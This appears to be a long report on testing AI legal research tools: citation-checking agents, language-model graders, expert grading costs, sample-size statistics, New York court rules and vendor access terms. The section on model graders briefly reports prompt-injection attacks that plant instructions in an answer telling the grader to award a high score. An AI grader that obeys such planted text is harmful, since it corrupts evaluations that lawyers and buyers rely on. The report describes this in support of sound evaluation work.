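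Many false alarms come from gaps in the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, most of them in formats specific to Westlaw or Lexis. A checker built on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of these, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. GPT-5 did better partly because it looked for other evidence, such as later opinions that cited the same case.

Other failures had little to do with law. More than a third of the errors that GPT-5 missed in a follow-up analysis went unnoticed because the agent ran out of steps, often after repeating a search that had already failed. The median excerpt had only two citations, but one brief in the researchers' collection had more than 1,000.

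The checkers also found over ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "587 U.S. 460" for a case at 567 U.S. 460. These tools are evidently already useful, though nobody should rely on them alone.

### Why misrepresented content is hard to catch

Five of the six agents had their lowest recall on wrong page numbers, although Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect across all systems. The two errors are hard to detect for different reasons. With page numbers, the problem is largely that the agents lacked access to them. Publishers added the official page breaks, and about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A checker with a Westlaw subscription could presumably do much better on page numbers.

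Access to Westlaw would not solve the problem of misrepresented content. The checker would still have to work out what the brief claims, find the relevant part of a long opinion, and decide whether the court adopted that view or only described it. One inserted error appears in a well-written sentence that cites a real case on the right subject. It changes the legal basis for a certain kind of lawsuit against members of the US Parole Commission from a statute about the District of Columbia to the Eighth Amendment.

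The inserted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because the researchers changed each holding enough to make it clearly wrong. They describe the benchmark as a lower bound on the difficulty. GPT-5 could therefore score below its 83 percent on briefs that stretch a holding slightly or present a losing argument as the ruling.

### The right case on the wrong page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models could check citations when they didn't have to find the sources themselves. Each model received a passage with one citation marked, together with the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page. Its only task was to classify whether the source supported the claim. Verma tested fourteen model configurations on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Some citations were correct, and others had been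 corrupted in one of three ways.

| What was wrong | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| A different page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models seem to check whether the source covers the same topic as the claim, and a different page of the same opinion usually does. In one example, a brief quoted a rule that courts must read statements "in context" and cited a decision about bonds for a Trump casino. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation on the false ground that the page contained a sentence about context. About two-thirds of GPT-5's missed errors came with a similarly invented justification, so a lawyer who reads the checker's explanation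 instead of the page could become more confident in a bad citation.

Most of the wrong-page examples included a direct quotation, and in 92 percent of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the page. An ordinary text search would have caught these errors. It would also flag some correct quotations that contain brackets or scanning errors, but it is still better suited to this check than a language model.

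Verma then told the models to look for quoted words and to reject a page that merely covers the same topic. This made them more likely to flag citations in general, so they caught more wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions, but also flagged more correct citations. GPT-4.1, for instance, went from catching 38 percent of wrong pages to 66 percent, while its false alarms rose from 11 to 23 percent.

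False alarms matter more in practice than in a benchmark, because most citations in most briefs are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 56 percent of wrong-page citations in court opinions and wrongly flagged 11 percent of correct ones. At those rates, in a brief with 100 citations, 3 of which point to the wrong page, it would find about two of the three errors and raise about eleven false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise only about four false alarms, but it would probably find just one error.

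Citing the wrong page is a less serious error than misstating a holding, because another page of the case may well support the claim. Occasionally the substituted page supports it too. Three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 percent of the time. The catch rates are therefore somewhat uncertain, and they don't measure how often software catches misstated holdings. They do show that recognizing a topic and verifying a claim are separate abilities.

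### Free tools, and an order for using them

The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers free software for the easiest check, which is whether a cited case exists. Its Citation Lookup page takes one citation at a time and opens the matching case, if there is one. Developers can use a related service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations, and a connector lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener. Hicks, writing for the organization, says Citation Lookup does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. The Free Law Project is also building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label.

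It makes sense to run the quick, reliable checks first. A lookup catches invented cases, a text search catches invented quotations, and a citator catches many overruled cases. A language model can then flag doubtful-looking claims, and a person can read the sources cited for them, along with any source the argument depends on.

The misdescribed authorities in *United States v. Farris* were all real, and searching their text would have exposed the three false quotations. If the draft had paraphrased its sources instead, someone would have had to read them to find the errors.

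None of these checks can find a case that the brief should have cited and did not.

### Should a model grade its own work?

Language models that misread cases when answering questions may misread the same cases when grading the answers, and a model might also favor answers written in its own style. If so, a vendor's claim that its product checks itself would be very weak evidence that the product is accurate.

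The first part of the objection is well supported when the grader has no answer key. Nagl cites research in which automated graders agreed with experts only on questions the graders could have answered correctly themselves. Such a grader is least reliable on the hard questions where a lawyer would want help. An answer key makes the task easier. GPT-5.4 only has to check whether an answer covers the twelve points that attorneys listed, not work out for itself when a Virginia company can stop paying for a broken trailer.

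The evidence on favoritism is weaker. Drozdov and colleagues report that each of their three candidate graders agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own company's models, and they take this as a sign that the graders were not lenient toward those answers. I don't think it shows that, because low agreement could mean that a grader was either too harsh or too generous, and the paper does not report which. The sample for each developer would also be small, since only 45 answers were split among several of them.

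Using a different company's model as the grader is sensible, but it is not an independent check on the law, because different models can make the same mistake. In a study of the Thai bar exam, three examiners disagreed about a point that the grading rules left open, and 22 of 26 automated graders scored in or near the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible, so agreement among the graders would have looked like confirmation of the majority's. Several legal benchmarks report only how well their automated graders agree with each other, which is little evidence of whether a lawyer would agree with any of them.

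Developers who know which grader will be used can also tailor their products to it. Nagl describes attacks that plant instructions in an answer telling the grader to award a high score. About 57 percent of these attacks succeeded against graders that use rubrics. Developers can also raise their scores without cheating, by adjusting a product until it gives the kinds of answers the grader tends to score highly.

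I think who wrote the grading criteria and who checked the results matter more than which model does the grading. A vendor could reasonably use its own model to grade thousands of answers if outside lawyers wrote the criteria and graded a sample without seeing the model's marks. I would trust a different model less if it had neither safeguard.

### What experts still have to do

Writing the criteria is the largest remaining task. Experts must decide which points are essential, which alternatives are acceptable and which errors should fail an answer on their own. Models can draft criteria, but in the comparisons Nagl reviews, their rubrics were worse than those written by experts.

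Experts also have to settle cases that the grading criteria don't cover. A tool might reach a sound conclusion through reasoning that isn't in the reference answer, or the law might be unsettled in a way that the question's author missed. It helps if the grader can set such answers aside instead of having to pass or fail them. The grader's confidence is a poor guide to which answers need attention, since the most damaging grades are both confident and wrong.

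Finally, someone has to audit the grading software. Nagl recommends starting with answers whose proper score is known. An empty answer or a copy of the question should score close to zero, and adding padding or an invented case should not raise a score. Lawyers should then grade a sample of real answers before they see the software's marks. The sample must include answers that the software passed, or the lawyers won't find the errors it missed.

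An audit also makes it possible to correct the reported hallucination rate. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. If a tool hallucinates on 20 percent of questions, the grader will report 20 percent, because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. If a later version hallucinates on only 2 percent, the same grader will report 6.5 percent, more than three times the true rate. A grader that was accurate enough for the tools of 2024 could therefore greatly overstate how often better ones hallucinate.

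The audit needs to be repeated whenever the grading model changes. In one study that Nagl cites, updates to a model shifted the severity of its grades by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. A legal product's score could rise or fall by that much even if its answers stayed the same.

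## What does expert evaluation cost, and how much can it measure?

An expert test of two AI legal research tools on 200 new questions would take roughly 1,240 hours, or about $250,000 at $200 an hour. A test of that size can show that a tool hallucinates often, but it can't reliably tell two fairly good tools apart or show that a tool hardly ever makes a mistake. The total is an estimate because Magesh and colleagues call hand grading expensive and time-consuming but give no figure, and other teams have published only parts of their costs.

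### Where the time goes

Most of the time spent on a new set of questions goes into writing them and deciding what a good answer must contain. Drozdov and colleagues report that each item in *Legal Research Bench*, made up of a question, a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric, took about four attorney-hours. At that pace, the 413 questions took about 1,650 hours, close to a year's work for one attorney.

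Some of this work is wasted. Vals AI dropped a question with the wrong jurisdiction because it noticed the mistake only after the vendors had ended its access. It caught a similar mistake early enough to correct that question and run it again.

Collecting answers is cheap when researchers can send questions through a programming interface. The models that Drozdov and colleagues tested cost between $0.24 and $7.34 per question, so running all 413 questions through the most expensive one cost about $3,000. Without a programming interface, someone has to paste in each question and copy out the answer. Vals AI also submitted every question to each product at least three times to reduce the effect of random variation.

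Grading takes a lot of expert time. Vals AI had about 1,000 answers to grade, including those written by lawyers, and at least two people scored each one. Vals AI gave the graders reference answers so they wouldn't have to research the law themselves, and it limited the number of products to keep time and costs manageable.

Longer answers make grading more expensive. Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words per answer in the Stanford test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 on *Legal Research Bench*. That is more than four times the length of the attorneys' reference answers. If checking time is proportional to length, one answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes as long to check as six or seven from the 2024 Westlaw tool.

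Researchers can spread the cost of writing questions over many tools, but they have to pay to collect and grade answers again for every new tool and major update. They also have to revise the questions when the law changes. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest saving a dated copy of each source, so that an old question remains a valid test of the law on that date. This avoids some rewriting, but most lawyers need to know whether a tool gets current law right.

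### Three published figures

Three benchmarks have published figures for expert time or pay. For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid legal experts to write reference answers and rubrics for questions about Chinese law. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how long similar work took, also for Chinese law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues estimated the value of the time lawyers spent judging documents.

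| Benchmark | Published figure | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexRubric | About $154,000 for 872 items, or $177 an item | Reference answers and rubrics, with three experts working on each item in turn | Selecting the questions; grading, which a language model does |
| JudgmentBench | About $48,500 for 3,069 judgments, or $16 a judgment | Lawyers' time spent scoring and comparing documents | Writing the tasks and rubrics, which the company Harvey supplied |
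| PLawBench | About 3 hours an item for 850 items, or 2,550 hours | Writing and cross-checking the items | Any amount of money; grading, which a language model does |

Each item in LexRubric cost $177, which paid for deciding how to grade answers to one question. Each judgment in JudgmentBench cost $16, which paid for grading one document or comparing two. The two costs aren't comparable because they cover different kinds of work, and a team starting from nothing would have to pay for both.

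Chen and colleagues removed items that did not separate strong models from weak ones, keeping 649 of the 872, so the cost per remaining item was about $237. The published total is probably an estimate rather than a sum of actual payments, because it equals the midpoint of the pay range ($44.10 to $73.50 per expert per item) multiplied by the number of expert rounds.

The $48,500 figure for JudgmentBench depends heavily on the assumed value of a lawyer's time. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and those recruited through Snorkel AI, a data company, at $125. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so nobody spent that amount. The total implies that the firms' lawyers contributed about 21 of the 242 hours, which is 9 percent of the time but 43 percent of the value. The total would be about $30,000 if everyone's time were valued at $125 an hour, and $242,000 at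 $1,000 an hour.

Pay also differs between countries. The $177 that bought three rounds of expert work in China would buy 53 minutes at $200 an hour.

Figures for the time experts spend checking answers can describe very different work. Scoring an answer against a rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes in JudgmentBench, which is too short to read several cited cases. Taranukhin and Shwartz budget 125 to 250 expert hours for a benchmark of 250 prompts, or 30 to 60 minutes per prompt. They call this comparable to LegalHalBench, a Chinese benchmark that took more than 200 hours of professional review, but LegalHalBench has 1,988 questions, so 200 hours is about six minutes per question.

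### What a given number of questions can show

The margin of error for a hallucination rate depends on the rate itself and the number of answers. For a 95 percent margin, the usual approximation is:

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of answers)

With 202 answers and a rate of 33 percent, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points in either direction. Halving it would take four times as many questions, or 808, and reducing it to 2 points would take more than 2,100. This margin covers only chance in which questions the researchers drew, not the possibility that their questions were harder than the ones lawyers normally ask.

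Evaluators need very few answers to disprove a claim that a tool never hallucinates. A tool that hallucinates 17 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 answers.

Showing that hallucinations are rare takes much more work. If a tool hallucinates on 1 percent of questions, the chance that it answers *n* questions without a hallucination is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 299 questions. About 300 answers without a hallucination are therefore enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent.

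A good tool could easily fail that test. If its true hallucination rate were 0.5 percent, half the limit, it would have only a 22 percent chance of answering all 299 questions without an error. The graders would also have to be almost perfect. If they wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound answers, a tool that never hallucinated would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. A second expert can reduce this problem by rechecking each flagged answer, which takes little time when few are flagged.

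Comparing two tools takes even more answers when their rates are close. If one tool hallucinates 17 percent of the time and another 12 percent, researchers would need about 780 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 202 answers from each, the chance is only about 30 percent, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the rates are the same. The Stanford test could distinguish Lexis+ AI from Westlaw's tool because the gap between their rates, 17 and 33 percent, was so large that about 115 answers per tool would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

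Giving both tools the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed to compare them. On 91 of the 413 questions in *Legal Research Bench*, one of the two leading models passed and the other failed. If their results had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 200. Questions that both models pass or both fail don't help determine which is better, so a comparison on shared questions can ignore them and the random variation they would otherwise add.

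The gap between these two models was still too small to confirm. Of the 91 questions that only one of them passed, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 and GPT-5.5 passed 39, a split that could easily be due to chance. If the same pattern continued, a test would need about 1,700 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Drozdov and colleagues compared each of their 13 models with the next one down the ranking, and only two of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. A difference of one place in the ranking is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, though a large gap can be informative.

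Testing more models on the same questions does not replace writing new ones. The 13 models produced 5,369 answers but tended to pass and fail the same questions. Drozdov and colleagues measured this tendency, and their figure implies that the answers give an estimate of the average pass rate about as precise as 930 independent answers would.

### A budget for comparing two tools

Suppose a research team wants to know whether one tool hallucinates less than another, and expects rates of about 17 and 12 percent. The budget below compares a test of 200 questions with one of 780. It assumes all work is paid at $200 an hour, which is about the average in Yang and colleagues' estimate.

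The assumed grading time is 30 minutes per answer for each of two experts. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect their benchmark to contain 1,500 to 3,000 claim-source pairs, so their 125 to 250 hours allow about five minutes per pair. At that rate, half an hour would cover an answer with six claims.

| Work | Assumed time | 200 questions | 780 questions | Repeats for each new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
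| Writing questions, reference answers and rubrics | 4 hours per question | $160,000 | $624,000 | No |
| Collecting answers from both tools | 6 minutes per answer | $8,000 | $31,000 | Yes |
| Grading by two experts | 1 hour per answer in total | $80,000 | $312,000 | Yes |
| Total | | $248,000 | $967,000 | |

The larger test costs almost four times as much and raises the chance of detecting the difference from about 30 percent to 80 percent. A team that can afford only the smaller test should probably choose a different question, such as whether either tool hallucinates on more than a quarter of answers.

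Testing another tool, or retesting one of these after an update, would cost about $44,000 with 200 questions and $172,000 with 780. If each of the two vendors released two major updates a year, retesting on the 200 questions would cost $176,000 a year, more than it cost to write the questions.

These totals are proportional to the hourly rate. The two tests would cost about $155,000 and $605,000 at $125 an hour, or about $1.2 million and $4.8 million at $1,000 an hour. The totals exclude product subscriptions, project management, and replacements for faulty questions.

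### What such a test would miss

Even a 780-question test would reveal little about rare errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 answers has about a 46 percent chance of never appearing in the test. If lawyers asked the tool 100,000 questions, that error would occur about 100 times.

Covering state law properly would be far more expensive. Writing 200 separate questions for each of the 50 states, or 10,000 in total, would cost about $8 million on the same assumptions, not including grading. It would also require lawyers who know each state's law.

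Researchers can't just translate a test for use in another country. Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that legal systems give different weight to codes, court decisions and scholarly commentary, so the rules for judging a source have to change along with the questions. Shi and colleagues built their benchmark around Chinese practice to make it realistic, and they accept that this limits its use elsewhere.

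Long documents take more time to grade and to write criteria for. Only 40 of the 850 items in PLawBench require drafting a legal document, while 750 require analyzing a case. Magesh and colleagues did not test how well CoCounsel drafts open-ended legal memoranda, and the Vals AI study did not test finding sources to support a particular argument. A tool could do well on short research questions and still build a weak argument in a long document.

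Most tests also stop after one answer, although real research usually involves follow-up questions. PLawBench includes 60 consultations in which the client's story omits important facts, and its rubrics give a model credit for asking about them. Grading the rest of the conversation is harder because each new question depends on the previous answer. Conversations with two tools may start with the same question but soon cover different issues, so experts can't write one set of reference answers in advance and would have to judge each conversation separately.

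### Ways to lower the cost

Sharing questions saves the most money. Writing 200 questions costs $80,000 per tool if a team tests two tools, but $16,000 per tool if the same questions are used to test ten. Shared questions also make results easier to compare. But vendors can tune their products to questions they have seen, and a language model may learn published answers in training. Every team that uses the set also inherits its gaps and any mistakes in its reference answers.

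Keeping questions private makes this kind of tuning harder. Drozdov and colleagues published only 5 of their 413 questions, and the Stanford team held back half of its set. But outsiders can't check whether the hidden questions are fair or the reference answers are right. The questions also become less private each time a team sends them to a vendor's product. A team could retire some questions after each round, but it would have to pay for new ones.

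A team can save on grading by asking the second expert to check only a sample. If that expert graded a quarter of the answers in the 200-question test, grading costs would fall from $80,000 to $50,000. As in the Stanford test, the first expert's grading mistakes on the other answers would go uncorrected. Having the experts grade fewer answers also saves money but widens the margin of error. With a hallucination rate of 33 percent, grading 100 answers instead of 202 would widen the margin from 6.5 to 9.2 percentage points.

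Taranukhin and Shwartz also suggest active sampling, in which experts focus on the cases they are likely to learn most from. Choosing answers that look suspicious will uncover more errors per hour, but their error rate will overstate the tool's overall rate. To correct for this, evaluators have to record how likely each answer was to be chosen and include some answers that looked sound.

Software can check the answers first, although its accuracy depends on the kind of check. Suppose 150 of a tool's 1,000 answers are hallucinated. An automated grader that catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound answers would flag about 160 in total. Experts could then check all the flagged answers and a random 200 of those that passed, grading about 360 answers instead of 1,000.

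The drawback is uncertainty about the errors the software missed. In this example, the software would pass about 840 answers, including 30 hallucinated ones, and the experts would expect to find about seven of those in their sample. They could then estimate the number missed only to within about 20 either way, which adds roughly two percentage points of uncertainty to the overall rate. For a tool with a hallucination rate near 15 percent, that may be acceptable in return for cutting the experts' work by almost two-thirds. It would be far too much for a team trying to show that a tool's rate is below 1 percent.

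## Can courts, bar associations and buyers get the evidence they need?

Courts, bar associations and buyers can get only a small part of the evidence they need. American ethics guidance lets lawyers decide how closely to check an AI tool's work based on the tool and the task, but current error rates for the leading commercial products do not appear to be public. One reason is that expert testing is expensive. Vendors also control access to their products, can refuse to take part in a study, and may release a new version before the results for the old one are published.

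### What the rules require

Most US jurisdictions have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's model rules. Magesh and colleagues identify two of these rules as directly relevant to AI. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes legal knowledge, thoroughness and preparation. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise assistants who are not lawyers, and legal scholars have applied it to AI tools.

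In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how lawyers' duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state bars and courts draw on it. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), it tells lawyers to gain a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, with help from others if necessary. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task, and they may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

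New York's rule, Part 161, took effect on June 1, 2026. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) permits lawyers and parties to use AI in preparing court papers and states that they should not have to disclose it. By May 2024, in contrast, more than 25 federal judges had issued orders telling lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI.

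Part 161 contains a model rule that each court may adopt or ignore, so it does not itself create a new duty to check. Where a court adopts the rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review the paper carefully and independently ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Signing the paper certifies that the person has done so, and a false certification can lead to sanctions. The rule applies equally to people without lawyers.

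Even where no court has adopted the model rule, anyone who signs a paper already certifies that it contains no frivolous legal argument or false statement of material fact. The model rule's certification is narrower. It clearly covers an invented case, but a real case cited for a point it does not support is not obviously "fabricated or fictitious". Other professional duties still apply to that error, but the certification focuses on invented cases, which are the errors software finds most easily.

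### Why proportionate checking needs error rates

Suppose a tool writes a memo with 20 statements of law, and a lawyer has time to check only ten of them thoroughly. Ten of the 20 summarize statutes, and the tool gets 1 percent of such statements wrong. The other ten describe how later courts treated a case, and the tool gets 15 percent of those wrong. If the lawyer checks the statements about later courts, the unchecked statements will contain an average of 0.1 errors, compared with 1.5 if the lawyer checks the statute summaries. A lawyer who knew only the tool's average error rate, 8 percent, would not know which ten to check.

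Williams thinks a lawyer needs to know how often a tool makes errors, how serious they are and how likely someone is to catch them. Williams borrows the idea of "appropriate reliance" from research on automation in settings such as cockpits and clinics. It means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by recording how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

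Lawyers can learn something from their own use of a tool, but less than they might think. If a lawyer fully checks 20 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The result also may not apply to other work. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and then asks it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. The tool could be much worse at the second task, even though the two may seem similar.

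### What New York's institutions ask for

Williams works at a New York appeals court and the University at Buffalo. The study covers ten documents or groups of documents that bind or guide people in New York's courts, including the competence rule, Part 161, the court system's AI policy for its own staff, bar association reports and training materials for lawyers. New York had 193,536 resident lawyers in 2025, more than any other state. It also has a full record of the hearings and reports that preceded its rule.

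Many of these documents call for measurements:

- Training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable.
- A state bar report on access to justice tells legal aid organizations to track error rates, hours saved and the share of outputs that reviewers accept the first time.
- In the same report, experts from the National Center for State Courts recommend independent testing.
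- A legal aid organization's general counsel listed seven questions that the field needs to answer, including how well AI can interview new clients. For lack of comparative legal studies, he cited research from medicine.

The state bar's AI committee acknowledged in 2026 that independent studies and benchmarks were not available, but told lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy. Under the court system's policy, general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal research and writing. The court system's technology division also approves particular products for staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it is good at any legal task.

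Williams argues that institutions without evidence prescribe procedures such as training, checklists and human review. A course can teach lawyers that citations need checking, and a review will catch some errors, but neither shows how often a particular tool fails at a particular task. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently. One of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway, and the court ordered the lawyer to attend training.

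Telling every organization to run its own tests has a different weakness. A legal aid office might try a tool on a few dozen documents and keep the results private, while another office repeats the work with different questions and a different definition of error. Both tests would be too small to show much, and nobody could combine their results. Williams objects that this approach leaves measurement to those least able to do it. One New York judge even improvised reliability experiments while deciding a dispute.

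Courts have good evidence about one kind of legal software, technology-assisted review, which lawyers use in large lawsuits to identify the documents they must hand over. The set of documents is fixed, so lawyers can label a sample by hand and estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. Courts have accepted such estimates for more than a decade. Answers from legal research tools are harder to test because checking one can take as long as doing the research, and an error rate that is tolerable in document review would be unacceptable for citations in a brief.

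Williams takes this contrast too far in saying that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents because each is unique. An error rate can show how often a tool goes wrong across a sample of similar tasks, even though it cannot show whether a particular memo is correct. Williams asks for such a rate elsewhere in the paper. The Stanford test reported separate rates for different types of question, which gives some evidence by task, although it is old and based on small samples.

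### Is it enough to check everything?

One could object that lawyers don't need error rates because they should check every citation anyway. That rule is clear and works for any product. Law firms don't measure a junior lawyer's error rate before requiring a partner to review the work, and a judge deciding whether to punish someone for citing an invented case has little reason to care how often the software invents them. New York's policy follows similar reasoning, giving people who submit papers the same duties whether or not they used AI.

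This seems right as a rule about who is responsible for a filing. It is less convincing as a reason to do without evidence, because reviewers miss some errors. Suppose a reviewer checks every statement in a 20-statement memo and catches 90 percent of the errors. If the tool gets 1 percent of statements wrong, about 2 percent of memos will still contain an error after review. If it gets 10 percent wrong, about 18 percent will. The tool's error rate therefore affects what reaches the court even when everyone follows the rule.

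Checking citations also cannot reveal a controlling case that the tool missed. It takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save, but Magesh and colleagues warn that lawyers who skip it without knowing the tool's risks neglect their duties of competence and supervision.

Buyers also need error rates to choose between products, because a duty to check every answer does not help them do that. Williams cites a 2026 survey of in-house legal leaders in which 83 percent could not measure whether their spending on AI was working.

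### Access on the vendors' terms

A law firm that subscribes to a product can type in test questions and grade the answers itself, but automating the test or bringing in outside experts is harder. LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) prohibit automated access and the use of outside AI agents without written permission. They also bar external professional service providers from being authorized users, so a firm apparently could not give an independent evaluator a login without LexisNexis' agreement.

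Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) similarly limit customers to using its services for their own internal business purposes and require permission for automatic connections to its data. Customers may share limited extracts of its content only occasionally, which could make it difficult to publish hundreds of graded answers. However, its *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) give customers ownership of the AI's output, though the company keeps its rights in any of its own material that the output includes.

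Vendors have legitimate reasons for some of these restrictions. Automated access would let a competitor copy a valuable database, and heavy traffic could slow the service for other customers. But the same restrictions keep out researchers who only want to ask 200 questions.

The contracts also leave most of the risk of error with the customer. LexisNexis provides its services "as is", disclaims liability for errors and omissions, and makes users responsible for verifying the information. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) requires a qualified professional to review any legal advice prepared with its AI. These terms are consistent with lawyers' duties, but they give customers little protection if a product performs worse than advertised.

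Customers may not know when a product has changed. LexisNexis reserves the right to change its services without notice. Thomson Reuters also allows for changes but promises not to alter a service's fundamental nature. A firm that tested a tool in January could therefore be using a noticeably different version in June.

### Why vendors decline

Studies that work with vendors can avoid many of these obstacles. Vals AI sent its 2025 questions to all but one of the products through programming interfaces, after checking with each vendor that the connection worked. In return, it tested products only with the vendor's explicit approval and let vendors withdraw before publication.

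The right to withdraw makes participation less risky for vendors, but it can bias the published results. Suppose four products score 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, and the two weakest withdraw. The published average would be 85 percent, although the average for all four is 75. Readers cannot correct for this because they don't know the missing scores. A vendor might also withdraw for reasons unrelated to its score, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean a low score.

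LexisNexis did not take part in the legal research study and had also opted out of Vals AI's February 2025 report on other legal tasks, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Some vendors had agreed to have their legal research tools tested for the February report but withdrew when Vals AI moved legal research into a separate study.

Artificial Lawyer gives several reasons why large vendors might stay out. Some have complained that scores are out of date by the time they are published. They could also argue that the tasks suit other products better. A single score leaves out much of what customers pay for, such as connections to a firm's own documents. A market leader also has more to lose than a start-up if it finishes even one point behind a competitor.

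According to the publication, some of these reasons are stronger than others. The delay is a fair concern, but it affects every participant. A company that sells a legal research product should be able to do well on legal research questions. In its view, the study would also have been much more valuable if it had included the large vendors, whose products most lawyers use.

Thomson Reuters had complained that the first Stanford study used a product for the wrong purpose, and it told Artificial Lawyer that researchers should work with the industry on such studies. Vals AI's rules largely meet both concerns, since it seeks vendors' consent and tests each product only on tasks it was designed for, but Thomson Reuters still did not take part in the legal research study. In its 2024 response to Stanford, Thomson Reuters had encouraged customers to compare its accuracy with that of other products.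 That would be much easier if the main competitors appeared in the same public test.

### Results that arrive too late

The first Stanford results, published in May 2024, already described an older version of Lexis+ AI, because LexisNexis had released the second generation in late April. By March 2025, when the journal accepted the final paper, LexisNexis had also introduced its Protégé assistant.

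Vals AI collected answers in July 2025 and published the results in mid-October. Thomson Reuters launched Deep Research in August, so if the test had included the company's existing product, the published score would have described a system that predated Deep Research.

Some delay is unavoidable, but it doesn't have to last months. The Stanford team released its Westlaw results three days after asking the last question. Peer review can follow, as it did there.

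One solution is to repeat the same test regularly. Williams cites a 2025 proposal by Franklin, Harrington and Park for a "living benchmark" that would be rerun every quarter. At the rates assumed in the earlier budget, testing two products on 200 questions each quarter would cost about $350,000 a year, plus the cost of writing and updating the questions.

### Who could run repeated tests

Several kinds of organization could run or pay for these tests, and each has a conflict of interest or a practical limit.

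| Organization | Advantage | Conflict or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | They know what customers ask and can test every release | They profit from good results and choose what to publish |
| Law firms | They have expert lawyers and paid subscriptions | They have little reason to share results with competitors |
| Law libraries | Their staff know the databases well and have no product to sell | They depend on vendors for access |
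| Courts | They buy research products and set rules for filings | Their advisory committees are not research teams, and a published rating could look like an endorsement |
| Bar associations | They write the guidance that needs the evidence and could spread the cost over many members | They would have to hire or commission expert testers |
| Public testing bodies | They have no commercial stake in the results | They would need legal experts, steady funding and access to the products |
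| Specialist testing companies | They have the software and experience to repeat tests quickly | Some of the vendors they test may also be their customers |

Vendors have data that nobody else can get. The 2026 terms for Thomson Reuters' legal AI products let the company use customers' questions and the tool's answers for evaluation, with automated safeguards to exclude sensitive material. The company could measure from these data how often the tool fails in ordinary use, which the Stanford test could not do. But many legal questions involve confidential facts, so the questions left after these exclusions might not be typical. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's grading unless it let independent lawyers check some of the answers.

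Magesh and colleagues welcome vendors' testing but consider it far from adequate. They note that audits led by vendors of facial recognition and hiring software failed to identify serious problems with accuracy and fairness. They are also concerned about relying on wealthy law firms to test the tools. Paul Weiss evaluated a product from the legal AI company Harvey but published no results, so smaller firms and legal aid offices could learn little from it.

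Their preferred model is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests facial recognition software from different vendors. A similar program for legal research would be harder to run because a new court decision can change the right answer to a legal question, whereas two photographs of the same person will always be a match. The agency would need lawyers to keep the questions current and grade the answers. Magesh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no trustworthy institution had yet emerged to run such tests in law.

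In 2024, Thomson Reuters proposed exploring a consortium with the Stanford team and others to develop and maintain legal benchmarks. It said the talks were at an early stage. Shared funding would reduce each member's costs, but a consortium that included vendors would still need rules to stop vendors from choosing the questions, seeing the answers in advance or blocking unfavorable results.

Vals AI did start one continuing test in 2026, a public leaderboard for *Legal Research Bench*. It can add new models quickly because AI developers sell access through programming interfaces and software grades the answers. But the benchmark's paper tested no commercial legal research products, so the leaderboard is of limited use to a firm choosing between LexisNexis and Westlaw.

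A large buyer, such as a state court system or a group of law firms, could negotiate for better access. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters can both give written permission for automated use, and the buyer could make that permission a condition of buying. It could also ask for notice of major changes, accounts for outside evaluators and the right to publish results. A small firm or legal aid office probably could not get those terms alone, but it would benefit if a larger buyer published its results.
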